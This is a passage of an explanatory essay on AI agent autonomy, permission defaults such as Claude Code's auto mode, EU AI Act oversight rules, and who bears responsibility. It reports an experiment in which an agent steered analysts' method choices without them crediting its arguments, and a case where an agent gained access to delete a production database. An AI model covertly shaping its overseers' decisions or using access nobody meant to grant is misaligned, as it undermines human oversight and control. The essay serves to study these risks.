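The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. At that rate, an agent that made 125 calls a day would take an irreversible action about once a day. The rate may be much higher for an agent that answers customers, because nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where one job can involve hundreds of small edits. The two percentages also don't show whether people were involved in the irreversible actions. About 270,000 calls had no apparent human involvement, and all 8,000 could be among them.

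### Settings and defaults in 2026

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had their own rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. By then, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed.

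These figures can't be compared directly with the 20% and 40% in the February study. A user who has written one rule may still get prompts for everything else, and someone who clicked "don't ask again" once may have been approving only a harmless command. But the figures show that many users had moved away from the product's original design, in which, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), every file write and shell command needed approval.

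Anthropic describes two ways users could avoid prompts before auto mode. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which was safer but needed more configuration for each new capability, or start it with an option that turned off all the prompts at once.

Auto mode then went from an optional feature to the default within five months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan |
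| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that it will become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week |
| By December | Default for terminal and VS Code sessions in newer versions, whatever the plan |

At launch in March, an administrator had to approve auto mode before a team could use it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported. In August, Anthropic kept it optional for Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud services, to give administrators time to review the change. The latest step makes auto mode the default for them too. Administrators can still choose another default or turn auto mode off, but they now have to act to keep the old arrangement.

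The switch most affected people who had never chosen a mode. In July, they would have had to approve most commands before Claude Code ran them. By late August, after a notice in the product, a reviewer model was making that decision for them. The change was least certain to reach people who had set bypass mode, which gives the least protection, as their default, because they might only get a one-time question about switching and could say no.

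GitHub made a similar change to which models are available. Under its *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), newly released models are on by default for business customers of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Previously, an administrator had to enable each one. GitHub gave four weeks' notice before the policy took effect on 26 August and provided a single setting for opting out. The policy does not change action permissions, but a new model may behave differently under the same permissions, so error rates a company measured on the old model may no longer apply.

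### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, as well as some AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The provider must build in suitable oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

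Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, which leaves room for the approach Anthropic favours. In its autonomy study, Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has an interest in this position because it sells a product that now asks for fewer approvals. The low catch rates in experiments with reviewers support its point about routine prompts, but they don't weaken the case for requiring approval for a few high-stakes actions.

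The Act does require confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera footage against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each rejects 60% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they reject 84%. The benefit is smaller if both mistake the same resemblance for a match, or if the second person knows what the first decided. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum cases, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, but EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule there where they consider it disproportionate.

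The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary coding agent, or one that handles the shop's refunds, will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

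### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer and a customer can also disagree about who may set limits. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

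Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ability also lets a developer train a model to pause or refuse. A military customer has reason to worry that a supplier could change which requests a system refuses after people have come to depend on it. A developer may know better than the customer where its model is unreliable, and may not want to supply it for uses in which a mistake could kill someone.

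The rulings concern the designations and do not settle which uses of Claude are acceptable. The same conflict can arise outside the military, because any customer that builds on another company's model depends on decisions it doesn't control. A contract can specify which uses are off limits, who may change the model's behaviour and how much notice the customer gets. If the parties can't agree, the customer can look for another supplier and the developer can decline the sale, though the Pentagon case shows that declining can be expensive when the customer is a government.

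### Whether a person decides

There is a good case for the common claim that AI systems do only what people have decided to let them do. An agent can't issue a refund unless people have connected it to a payment system and created a key that permits refunds. Even a default that users never notice was chosen by people at the company that makes the product. This fits the view of Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design decision.

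Anthropic's data give this some support. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and changes to the product mattered as well as the model's abilities. But Anthropic also concludes that an agent's autonomy comes from the model, the user and the product together, not from any one of them alone.

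Several people can each make a sensible decision and still produce a system that none of them chose. Suppose a developer at the shop sets up a coding agent to write sales reports. She gives it a Stripe key that can only read data, and lets it run any Python command without approval because reading payments changes nothing. Two months later, a colleague who doesn't know the agent uses that key needs a script for issuing refunds, so he adds write permission to it. The agent can now issue refunds from a Python script without anyone's approval.

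The agent's access can change again without anyone mentioning refunds. If the developer switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends her broad Python rule and a reviewer model checks the script. The rule applies again as soon as she switches back to manual approval.

People also form habits they wouldn't choose as a policy. Someone might click "don't ask again" just to finish the task at hand, but the rule may remain for months. An agent can also find access that nobody meant to give it, as happened at PocketOS. Somebody created the token that made the connection possible, but nobody decided that a coding agent should be able to delete the production database.

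Agents can also produce more work than the people responsible for it can review. A study of Anthropic's own workforce found that by August 2026, employees' interactive agents were running for six times as long as the employees worked. In some teams, reading everything these agents produced could have taken more than half the working week, ixbt.com reports in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The sixfold figure measures computing and tool time, not useful work, but anyone who wants to review the results still needs time to do so.

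Even when a person decides deliberately, an agent may have shaped the decision. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes how Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 analysts. The analysts used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options, such as measuring yield per hectare or per unit of cost. A coin toss secretly determined which option the agent would argue for. The agent was not allowed to misrepresent the data and had to change its position if the evidence went against it.

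The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without influence, about 50% would have matched by chance, so the coin toss determined at least 72% of the choices. If the other 28% were independent of the agent, half of them (14% of all choices) would still have matched its preference, for a total of 86%.

Analysts who had already stated a preference changed their minds in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Just over half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

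UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered only one task, and the researchers had deliberately given the agents strong preferences. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when it didn't. The experiment didn't test decisions about permissions. Still, the result weakens the idea that a person's signature shows who determined the outcome. In normal use, no coin toss sets the agent's preference, and it may be one that nobody chose, as the researchers warn in a passage quoted in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

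### What follows for responsibility

If a person always decides, whoever made each decision can be held responsible for it. After an unwanted refund, an investigator would ask who connected the agent, who widened the key's permissions and who chose the mode, and hold each person responsible for what they could have foreseen. This gives people a reason to be careful. It also makes product makers responsible for their defaults, because a user who never opened the settings made no decision about them.

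In practice, this approach can put too much blame on whoever clicked last. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and deployers should share the burden of oversight, which now falls almost entirely on users, and that products rarely give users the means to do it well. They also cite an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practised its operator is when something goes wrong. A company that lets its reviewers lose their skills bears some responsibility for what they miss.

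If nobody decided on the system as a whole, responsibility can't depend on finding the person who did. In the shop's case, both employees could truthfully say they never authorised refunds by an agent. Responsibility then has to depend on control instead of intention, so the shop is responsible for whatever its agent can do. Courts have taken a similar approach in holding companies liable for what their chatbots tell customers. This gives the injured party someone to hold responsible, but it can be hard on a deployer when a supplier's update caused the problem. A contract can shift some of the cost back to the supplier.

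Compensation for people outside the company is better based on who had control than on who made each decision, because outsiders can't be expected to reconstruct the company's settings. Individual decisions matter more for working out what went wrong and who should change what. Making one named person responsible for the combination of settings helps with both. Every few months and after each major update, that person could check what each key permits and which actions run without approval. Standing rules could expire unless somebody renews them. At the shop, comparing the key's new write permission with the rule for Python commands would have revealed the problem before the agent issued any refunds.
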